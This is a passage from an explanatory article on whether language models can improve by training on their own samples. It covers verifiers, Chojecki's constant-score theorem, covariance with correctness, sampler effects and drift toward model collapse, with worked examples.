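# Does self-training need a verifier? How to judge whether a model can improve from its own samples

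## What a self-training loop is and what counts as a verifier

Self-training means updating a machine-learning model on its own outputs. Engineers have done this since the 1960s, first with machines that detect patterns in noisy signals, later with image classifiers, and now with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is appealing because a language model can write any number of worked solutions, while human experts write them slowly and at greater cost. But if a model trains on text it could already write, it is unclear where an improvement would come from. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) presents a theorem that such training brings no expected gain unless something in the procedure scores the samples unequally. Whatever does this scoring is called a verifier, so the term is broader than it may sound.

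### One round of the loop

Suppose a language model attempts a maths problem eight times. The correct answer is 18, but four attempts end in 12, three in 18 and one in 7. An engineer trains the model on some of these attempts and discards the rest. The next round starts from the updated model. Every self-training loop repeatedly samples outputs, scores them and updates the model. Chojecki calls the parts that carry out these steps the generator, the verifier and the updater.

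The eight attempts differ because a language model samples from a probability distribution over texts. For a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible output *y*. It produces an output by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each draw depends on the text so far. The model's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities.

Some settings change how a model samples without changing its parameters. Temperature, written *T*, raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose the answer is a single token, with probability 0.5 for 12, 0.375 for 18 and 0.125 for 7. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called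 greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold *p*, then drops the others and rescales. With *p* at 0.8, the model never answers 7. Researchers routinely use such settings. For example, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, drew 32 solutions per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 when they tested models on competition maths.

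The update is usually either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, in small steps that raise the probability of those texts. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other texts must fall. If the engineer keeps the three attempts that reached 18, fine-tuning moves probability towards 18 and away from 12 and 7. Reinforcement learning gives each output a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. Keeping or discarding a sample amounts to giving it a reward of 1 or 0.

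One widely used variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With three right answers out of eight, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

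Researchers often measure the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that gives the correct answer, 18, with probability 0.375 has a pass@1 of 0.375 and a pass@8 of 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁸, or about 0.98. So a model can fail on most single tries at a problem and still almost always solve it within eight.

### What counts as a verifier

A verifier usually means something that checks correctness, such as a test suite. Chojecki uses the word more broadly, for any function *V* that gives a prompt and an output a numerical score, which the loop uses to weight its samples. In the formal version, each sample in a batch receives a weight proportional to exp(β*V*), where β sets how sharply the weights follow the scores. If *V* gives all eight attempts the same score, each gets a weight of one eighth, and the verifier is trivial because it favors none of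 them. Anything that makes some samples count more than others is a non-trivial verifier. Examples include compilers, reward models (networks that predict which answer a person would prefer), and written criticism from another model.

A verifier can be non-trivial under this definition without being accurate. A check against the answer key and a majority vote are both non-trivial, but the check keeps the three attempts that reached 18, while the vote keeps the four that reached 12 and so trains the model towards a mistake.

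Two distinctions help in finding the verifier in a procedure. A verifier is explicit if someone added a scoring step to check quality, and implicit if the unequal weighting arises some other way. Its signal is internal if the score depends only on the model's own probabilities, answers or judgements, and external if it depends on something outside the model. People often confuse the two distinctions, which is understandable because the best-known explicit checks are also external. However, an explicit check can also use an internal signal.

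| Example | How samples come to count unequally | Explicit or implicit | Internal or external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The rules determine who won, and winning play gets a higher score | Explicit | External |
| Unit tests | A computer runs the code, and programs that pass count | Explicit | External |
| Answer key | Attempts count if their final answer matches the key | Explicit | External |
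| Majority vote | Attempts count if they give the model's most frequent answer | Explicit | Internal |
| Model confidence | Attempts count more if the model gave them high probability | Explicit | Internal |
| Truncated sampling | Unlikely tokens never enter the training set | Implicit | Internal |

The external entries differ in how much work people must do to provide the signal. Once a game engine or a test suite exists, it can score an unlimited number of attempts, but an answer key covers only the problems that someone has already solved. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do, describes the key as research done in advance that makes it trivial to check a proposed answer to a competition problem.

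He and colleagues collected the reward formulas used for the internal entries. Majority voting gives an output a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common among *N* samples, and 0 otherwise. One confidence reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in the output. Another is the negative of the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. He and colleagues call all of these rewards "intrinsic", which matches the internal column. They count self-verification, in which a model judges its own answers, as external, reasoning that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. If we classify rewards by where the signal comes from instead of by difficulty, a model's verdict on its own answer is internal unless the verdict draws on something else, such as the output of a program.

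Truncated sampling is an unusual entry in the table because people don't usually use top-p sampling to grade answers, but it still selects among them before any scoring step. If an engineer samples with *p* at 0.8 and fine-tunes on every output, the answer 7 has a weight of zero relative to the model's untruncated distribution, while 12 and 18 each have a weight of 1/0.875, or about 1.14. The combination missing from the table, implicit and external, also occurs. If people post only the chatbot drafts they like, and a later version of the chatbot trains on those posts, their preferences have filtered the data even though no one set up a filter.

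### From self-taught detectors to language models

Self-training is half a century older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. The machine converges to the optimal detector when a teacher supplies the right answers. When Scudder replaced the teacher with the machine's own output, it no longer converged to the optimum, but he found that in any practical case it performs almost as well. Fralick (1967), in *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*, described a machine that readjusts itself to be more selective towards patterns as it recognises them.

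This line of work became known as decision-directed learning, which *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), gives as another name for self-training. In the classifier version, an algorithm first learns from a small set of labelled examples. It then predicts labels for unlabelled ones, adds some of these "pseudo-labels" to the training set and learns again. Usually it adds only predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The survey gives an early, informal version of Chojecki's claim when it explains that a classifier that labelled everything at once and retrained would perform no better than the original.

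This does not always hold, however. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a neural network on handwritten digits with labels for only 600 images, and labelled every other training image with the network's own top guess, with no confidence threshold. The test error fell from 8.57 to 5.03 percent. The labelling rule itself selects, because it gives the top class full weight and its rivals none. If the network gives "3" a probability of 0.6, Lee's method trains on "3" as though it were certain. Had Lee drawn labels at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, no class would have gained an advantage.

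Lee noted that the method is in effect entropy regularisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. They added a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled data, weighted by a coefficient λ, and showed that an existing form of self-training is the case λ = 1. Unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels unless the modeller assumes some relation between the two, and the usual assumption is that classes form well-separated clusters. In simulations where that held, the average error was 14.1 percent, against 14.9 percent for training on the labelled examples alone. When the class boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, the λ that did best in cross-validation (testing on labelled examples held back from training) was close to zero, and the method did about as well as training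 without the unlabelled data. Confidence was therefore a useful score only where confident predictions tended to be correct, and checking that required labelled data.

In a short note, *Verification, The Key to AI*, Richard Sutton (2001), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the general principle that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it in order only as far as it "can verify that knowledge itself". His examples are game programs. The chess computer Deep Blue checked its moves by searching through their consequences, but it scored positions with a function that people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function. "Itself" means that the system must carry out the check, but the signal it uses need not be internal. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) observed that verifying even "there is a book on the table" involves the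 sight and feel of picking up the book.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the language-model version of the loop in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a set of questions with known answers. They prompted the model with a few worked examples so that it would write a rationale, a chain of reasoning steps, before each answer. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned on them, and used the improved model to generate the next training set. Each fine-tuning run started from the original model to avoid overfitting.

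The filter gives no training signal on questions the model gets wrong, so the model stops improving once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added "rationalization". They gave the model the correct answer to a failed question as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and trained the model on that rationale with the hint removed. The loop therefore used the answer key both to filter finished attempts and to provide hints in the prompt.

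On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5 percent, 12.5 points above the same model trained to answer directly and close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On addition problems with numbers of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds. The original model, prompted with worked examples, scored less than 1 percent on two-digit sums.

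Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as a model improving itself. The model does write its own rationales, but the description is misleading because the signal for which ones to keep comes from an answer key. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) later described the core of the method more precisely as "sampling and verification". The verification is partial because the filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question, so a blind guess passes one time in five and carries its bad reasoning into the training set. Chojecki treats the STaR filter as practically noise-free because its decision is deterministic, which is true for the answers but not for the reasoning.

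Zelikman and colleagues also wrote the filter as a reward, in a formula that links STaR to the general theory. For question *x*ᵢ with known answer *y*ᵢ, the model samples a rationale *r̂*ᵢ and an answer *ŷ*ᵢ, and the update that raises the expected number of correct answers is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

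The factor ∇ log *p* is the gradient of the sample's log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to raise that log-probability fastest. The indicator **1** equals one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so wrong attempts contribute nothing to the update. STaR only approximates this update, because it decodes greedily and takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

### The claim

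In a December 2025 paper, Chojecki replaces the indicator with an arbitrary score *V*. He argues that if *V* is the same for every sample, the expected update is zero, and the expected gain on any battery of tests is therefore also zero to first order. He calls a non-trivial verifier "necessary". He also claims that, under mild regularity conditions, for any smooth rule that updates a model's parameters, some score *V* would produce the same average update through weighted training on the model's own samples. He concludes that every such self-update contains a verifier, even if nobody put one there.

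The existence result also holds for updates that make the model worse, so finding an implied score in a procedure is not evidence that the procedure works. The necessity result does rule something out, but it applies only to an average over possible batches, for a small step, on samples from the current model.

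## Writing out the update: why a constant score gives no expected gain

The necessity result is Corollary 3.8 of Chojecki's paper. Its proof takes a few lines and uses only the fact that the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one.

### The proof

Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives output *y* to prompt *x*. Statisticians call the gradient of log π(*y* | *x*), which also appears in the STaR update, the score function. The name is confusing here because it has nothing to do with the verifier's score *V*. Write it as *s*(*x*, *y*), with one component per parameter. Averaged over the model's own samples, the update is

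$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[V(x,y)\,s(x,y)\right].$$

Each sampled output pulls the parameters towards making that output more likely, and *V* sets the strength of the pull. Now let *V* equal the same number *c* for every output. For any prompt,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[c\,s(x,y)] &= c\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\\
&= c\sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x)\\
&= c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\\
&= c\,\nabla 1 = 0.
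\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the average written as a sum weighted by probability. The second follows because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity, so π cancels. The third moves the gradient outside the sum. The probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of the sum is zero.

The model's test score is a function *F* of its parameters. A small step of size η changes *F* by about η times the inner product of ∇*F* with the update. The update averages to zero over possible batches, so the expected gain in test score is also zero to first order.

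A small example shows how the pushes cancel. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B is correct. Each answer has an adjustable number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and rescaling them to sum to one. The score function for B's logit is +0.7 when the model samples B, which happens 30% of the time, and −0.3 when it samples A or C, which happens 70% of the time. The average push on B's logit is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. A common answer gets smaller upward pushes than a rare one but gets them more often, and the pushes on the logits for A and C also average to zero.

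The result also follows from the fact that fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the training texts. With unlimited samples from a model, no other model can give those samples a higher average log-probability than the model that generated them. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, write the gradient of the fine-tuning loss as minus the average score function under the distribution the samples came from. This average is zero when the samples come from the model itself. *Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step and are trained with a different loss.

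The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *DIA* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models to control robots, proves the identity for any factor that does not depend on the sampled output. If a verifier gave 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one, the expected update would still be zero, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect it.

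### Scores that are almost constant

Few real verifiers give every sample exactly the same score, but the expected gradient also approaches zero as the scores for a prompt approach a constant. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for each prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the output length and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a model learns as little from a prompt on which every sample is equally bad as from one on which every sample is equally good.

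They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for training language models on text generation with rewards. On those prompts the reward was low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little to raise it. A short round of fine-tuning on human-chosen outputs first helped, because the model's samples then differed in reward. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1 percent of the prompts was enough to reach 96 percent of the reward they got from fine-tuning on all of them.

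GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers get scores that differ only by noise in the second decimal place, GRPO scales those differences up to the size of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. An almost constant score then produces full-sized updates in random directions.

When all the scores in a group are exactly equal, they still produce no update, and some engineers drop such groups. *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025), which studies models that evaluate their own answers about images and text, discards them because the parameters would then change only through a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier version, which is unrelated to quality. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with and without such a filter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 70.6 percent with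 the filter and 71.2 percent without it. We would expect a small difference if the discarded groups carry no information.

### Every update has an implied score

Corollary 3.8 starts from a score and derives the update. Chojecki's Theorem 3.6 starts from an update *v* and constructs a score that would produce it. The construction uses the Fisher information matrix,

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x,y)\,s(x,y)^{\top}\right],$$

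which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If *G* is invertible, define

$$a = G^{-1}v, \qquad V(x,y) = a\cdot s(x,y).$$

Putting this *V* into the formula for the update gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V s] = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}]\,a = G\,G^{-1}v = v.$$

The implied score of an output is the rate at which its log-probability would grow if the parameters moved in the direction *a*. Chojecki calls this score a potential.

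An update that raises the logit of the wrong answer A by 0.15 and lowers the logit of the correct answer B by 0.15 makes the model worse. When each answer has its own logit, the expected update to a logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Dividing each change by the answer's probability gives the implied scores, which are 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 for A, −0.15/0.3 = −0.5 for B and 0 for C. (Adding the same number to all three logits changes no probability, so *G* is not strictly invertible here, but the construction works because this update has no component in that direction.) Reinforcement learning with these scores would produce exactly this harmful update on average. The procedure therefore has an implicit verifier, but that verifier gives a higher score to the wrong answer A than to the correct answer B.

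The theorem is only a way of rewriting updates, because its proof doesn't depend on where *v* came from. Chojecki defines a class of updates computed from the current model's samples, but the argument works equally well for a fine-tuning step on an encyclopedia or a step in a random direction.

It doesn't identify the scoring rule either. Chojecki describes the constructed *V* as the unique potential that reproduces the update, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the expected update, so scores of 1.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for A, B and C would produce the same one as 0.3, −0.5 and 0. The scoring rule is much less determined for a language model, because possible texts vastly outnumber parameters and many different rules lead to the same parameter change.

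An older form of this construction is known in reinforcement learning as "compatible function approximation". *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) traces it to work by Sutton and colleagues in 1999 and by Kakade in 2001. The method fits a known reward by least squares, using the components of the score function as predictors, and the fitted coefficients are the vector *a*. So if a procedure contains a scoring rule, Chojecki's *V* is the part of that rule that a small change in the network's parameters can express.

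Goyal and Yadav give an experimental case in which the same implied preference for likely outputs helps one model and harms another. They study sharpened sampling, which makes a model's likely outputs even more likely. Suppose the model and the data it should match are both bell curves centred on zero. Sharpened samples cluster more tightly than the model's curve, so training on them narrows it. This helps if the model's curve was wider than the data's and harms if it was narrower.

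Goyal and Yadav tested the reverse operation, which fine-tunes a model briefly on its own samples and then moves its parameters in the opposite direction. They trained 30 diffusion models to be too narrow, with 0.8 times the target's covariance, and 30 to be too wide, with 1.2 times. With the same self-training procedure, reversal improved all 30 narrow models and worsened all 30 wide ones on both of their measures. Predicting the result therefore required knowing both what the procedure favoured and how the model differed from the target.

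### When a score raises accuracy

A useful condition has to compare the score with correctness. It is simplest to derive when the model can adjust the probability of each answer freely, as with the separate logits for A, B and C, and when the update is a natural-gradient step. A natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix, so that the size of a step depends on how much the probabilities change and not on how the parameters encode them. On a free distribution, the new probability of each answer is

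$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta V(y)}}{Z},$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves this and credits the form to Kakade, and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) still uses it as the standard definition. For a small step,

$$\pi'(y) \approx \pi(y)\left[1 + \eta\,(V(y) - \bar V)\right],$$

where *V̄* is the average score under the current model. Let *C*(*y*) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that accuracy is the average of *C*. Then

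$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} \approx \eta\sum_y \pi(y)\,(V(y)-\bar V)\,C(y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, C).$$

To first order, accuracy rises if the score's covariance with correctness is positive, falls if it is negative and stays the same if it is zero. A constant score has zero covariance with correctness, so Corollary 3.8 is a special case of this result in this setting.

Evolutionary biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that selection changes a trait's average in a population by the covariance between the trait and fitness. This also holds for traits that an individual either has or lacks. Here the answers are the population, the verifier's score is fitness, and correctness is the trait. The connection is exact enough that *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a training method from the replicator equation, the standard model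 of selection among competing types.

In the three-answer example, accuracy starts at 0.3. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The average of *V* × *C* is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the average score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.45 × 0.3 = +0.105. It also equals 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.3), where the last factor is Youden's index. The table compares this verifier with four others, using the exact formula for a step of η = 0.1.

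| Verifier | Average score for A | Average score for B (correct) | Average score for C | Covariance with correctness | Accuracy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.321 |
| Accepts 80% of correct, 30% of wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.105 | 0.311 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Rewards the most common answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.285 |

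The coin toss gives different scores to different samples, so it passes Chojecki's test for a non-trivial verifier, but it brings no expected gain. On this question, rewarding the most common answer is worse than having no verifier, because that answer is wrong. On a question where A was correct, the same rule would have a covariance of +0.25.

Anyone who estimates the covariance from data should calculate it separately for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90 percent accuracy, and half are hard, with 10 percent, and a verifier gives 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one. The covariance pooled over all answers is +0.2, which looks good, but the covariance within each question is zero, and so is the expected update.

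*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that plain gradient ascent on softmax weights only resembles the replicator equation, while natural gradient ascent matches it. A plain step changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability, which favours answers that are already common and can reverse the sign of the change in accuracy. Suppose a judge gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0.8 and C a score of 0. The covariance with correctness is +0.018, because the judge rightly rejects C, so a small natural-gradient step raises accuracy. A plain gradient step of size η changes accuracy by −0.0068η, because A's logit rises much more than B's. If a verifier treats all wrong answers alike, as the 80/30 verifier does on average, both kinds of step move accuracy in the same direction.

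A real network also shares its parameters across questions and answers, so it can't adjust each probability separately. For a natural-gradient step, the covariance formula still holds if we replace *V* and *C* with their least-squares fits to the score function, averaged over prompts. A verifier can track correctness well and still produce little gain if no small change in the network's parameters can separate right answers from wrong ones. The simple covariance therefore measures the verifier's signal, but finding out how much of that signal the model learned requires a held-out test after training.

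### What the proof assumes

Corollary 3.8 is a correct statement about a particular kind of step. Four assumptions matter when applying it to a real procedure.

- The samples come from the unmodified model. Otherwise the probability that weights each sample no longer cancels the one inside the score function. Changing the temperature breaks this assumption, and so does top-p sampling. Drawing samples from an earlier version of the model breaks it too, and training on all of them pulls the current model back towards that version on average.
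- The step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient, with nothing added. A drift penalty like the one in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* moves the model even when all scores are equal. The optimizer can also introduce a bias. With one sample per step, B's logit gets +0.7 three times in ten and −0.3 seven times in ten. An optimizer that kept only the sign of each number would lower B's logit on average, and C's even more, and so shift probability towards A. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each component by its recent size and so lies somewhere between these two cases. Larger batches make the noise more symmetric and weaken the effect.
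- The step is small enough for first-order effects to dominate. With a very large batch this matters less, because the model is already the best fit to its own samples and even a long fine-tuning run would leave it nearly unchanged.
- The test before and after training uses the same sampling as the training itself, and the test score changes smoothly with the parameters. Greedy decoding is not smooth. If A leads B by a hair, a tiny random update can flip the model's answer from wrong to right, or the reverse on another question.

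The choice of sampler at test time can create an apparent gain. Suppose an engineer samples with top-p at 0.8, which removes answer C, and fine-tunes until the model reproduces these samples exactly. Its probabilities are now 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. When the model is tested without truncation, its accuracy has risen from 0.3 to 0.375. But users who already ran the old model with top-p at 0.8 were getting 0.375 before the training and still get 0.375 afterwards, because the training only moved the sampler's effect into the parameters.

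Goyal and Yadav observed a stronger version of this mismatch. In each of four settings, reversing a self-training step improved the samples from the distorted sampler for all 30 models. But when they measured the models through a much more faithful sampler, 16 or 17 of the 30 had become significantly worse. The parameter change was compensating for the sampler's distortion. In a separate experiment, they kept the models and the update fixed and changed only the number of sampling steps used for testing, from 10 to 980. The update went from helping every model to harming every model.

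### The second-order term

Even when all the other assumptions hold, a constant score gives zero expected gain only to first order. Suppose the model takes a step ηc*s* after one sample. Expanding the test score *F* one term further gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F] \approx \eta c\,\nabla F\cdot\mathbb{E}[s] + \frac{\eta^2c^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^{\top}Hs\right],$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *F*, which describes its curvature. The first term is zero by Corollary 3.8. In the second term the score function appears twice, so pushes in opposite directions no longer cancel.

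Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, worked this out for a choice between two answers with natural-gradient steps. If *x* is the probability of the correct answer, α the step size, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the average rewards for the correct and the wrong answer, the expected change in *x* per step is

$$\alpha x(1-x)(r_1-r_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m.$$

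They compare the two terms to selection and mutation in a population. The quantity *m* depends on the rewards, their noise and the baseline, which is any fixed number subtracted from the reward. If both answers always earn the same reward *r* and there is no baseline, the selection term is zero, but *m* equals *r*², so the mutation term remains and pushes *x* towards one half.

With α = 0.1, *r* = 1 and *x* = 0.3, the formula predicts an expected gain of 0.002. An exact calculation gives nearly the same result. With probability 0.3 the model samples the correct answer and *x* rises to 0.374, and with probability 0.7 it samples the wrong one and *x* falls to 0.271, for an average of 0.3019. A constant score has therefore raised expected accuracy, and it would do the same for every question on a test made up of such questions. But the model hasn't learned anything. If it had started at 0.7,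 its expected accuracy would have fallen by the same amount, and even at 0.3 a single step makes the model worse seven times in ten.

Ordinary gradient steps have a similar term. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives one for two-action games. It is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*) times the variance of the update. Chojecki's second-order result, the variance inequality, assumes the worst case, in which curvature reduces the expected gain, but in the example with *x* = 0.3 curvature increases it.

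So a non-trivial verifier is necessary only in the limit of small steps. That limit is still informative, because the constant score's effect shrinks faster than the verifier's gain as the step size falls. At a step size of 0.1, the verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones gives a gain of 0.0105 per step to first order, about five times the effect of the constant score. At a step size of 0.01, the ratio is about fifty. Averaging over a larger batch also reduces the constant score's effect, which comes entirely from sampling noise.

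The noise matters more over a whole training run than these averages suggest. Adding a constant to every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that it can change where training ends. They trained a model with natural-gradient steps to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 0. They used a baseline of −1, which raised both scores by one. Even the worse option then had a positive score, so choosing it made it more likely. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent settled on the worse option, from the smallest step size to the largest. This happened even though the scores ranked the options perfectly and their covariance with the right choice was positive throughout. Chung and colleagues also proved that any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this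 failure in the two-option case, because choosing the worse option then lowers its probability.

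## What happens when samples are reused without selection

Corollary 3.8 describes an average over possible batches. A training run uses one batch per round, and each batch moves the model slightly in a random direction. The next round samples from the moved model, so these movements accumulate. Over many rounds, a model can change a great deal while its expected accuracy stays the same.

### Drift on a single question

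Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time. In each round an engineer draws *N* answers, keeps all of them, and refits the model so that its probability of a correct answer equals the share of correct answers in the batch. This is a much larger step than a gradient update, but it simplifies the arithmetic. If *a* is the current probability, the number of correct answers *K* follows a binomial distribution, and the new probability is *a*′ = *K*/*N*. The mean of *a*′ is *a*, so the expected accuracy stays at 30 percent in every later round. The variance of *a*′ is *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*.

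With *N* = 10, the first batch contains exactly three correct answers only 27 percent of the time. Otherwise accuracy changes, perhaps to 20 or 40 percent, and the next round starts from the new value with no tendency to return to 30 percent. The first batch has a 2.8 percent chance of containing no correct answers. The refitted model then gives the correct answer a probability of zero and can never sample it again. Likewise, after a batch with only correct answers, the model can never sample a wrong one. Every run eventually reaches one of these two states. Since the average accuracy over runs must stay at 0.3, the model ends up always right with probability 0.3 and always wrong with probability 0.7. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives this result for any starting probability.

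The product *a*(1 − *a*) measures how undecided the model still is, and its expected value after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[a'(1-a')] = a - \left(a^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{N}\right) = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)a(1-a).$$

With ten samples per round it shrinks by a tenth each time on average, and about 12 percent of it remains after 20 rounds.

Population geneticists call this neutral drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the previous one, and gene variants spread or vanish by chance even when none has an advantage.

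Average accuracy on a benchmark can hide drift. Suppose the model's answers to 500 questions like this one drift independently until it is certain about each. It now always gets about 150 right and the other 350 wrong, so average accuracy is still 30 percent, give or take two points. But pass@8 has fallen from 94 percent to about 30, because further attempts only repeat the first. In a real network, the questions share parameters, so the answers don't drift independently and the average can move further from 30 percent.

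Drift is slower when each round changes the model less. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a collection of texts in which generated text, based on *M* sampled words, replaces a fraction α each round. The expected share μ of any group of words stays constant, and the variance of that share per round is α²μ(1 − μ)/*M*. The same formula applies to a model that moves only a fraction α of the way towards each batch. With α = 0.1 and the same batch size, one round has a hundredth of the variance of a full refit. Ten such rounds move the model roughly as far as one refit, with about a tenth of the variance.

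In text, drift removes rare words first. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred once has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round and about an 84 percent chance of being gone by the tenth. A word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to remain after ten rounds.

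### The Gaussian case

The same thing happens when a model fits a bell curve to *n* samples from its previous bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Write *x̄* for the average of the samples. Then

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 - n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

The first sum on the right averages *n*σ². The second term averages σ², because the sample mean has a variance of σ²/*n*. The maximum-likelihood fit divides the result by *n*, so

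$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma'^2] = \frac{n\sigma^2-\sigma^2}{n} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted curve is slightly too narrow. With *n* = 100 samples per round, about 37 percent of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds and 0.7 percent after 500.

The mean also changes randomly from round to round. After *k* rounds, its variance across runs is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ], which equals the variance that the curves have lost on average. Each run's curve narrows while the means of different runs move apart, just as some runs on the single question end up always right and others always wrong.

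Dividing by *n* − 1 removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't stop the narrowing. The expected variance stays constant, yet Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still converges to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is one, and products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, a rise of 50 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the original. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs reach very large variances. With *n* = 100, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13 percent without it.

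### Experiments on language models

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse a model loses information about rare events, and in late collapse it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

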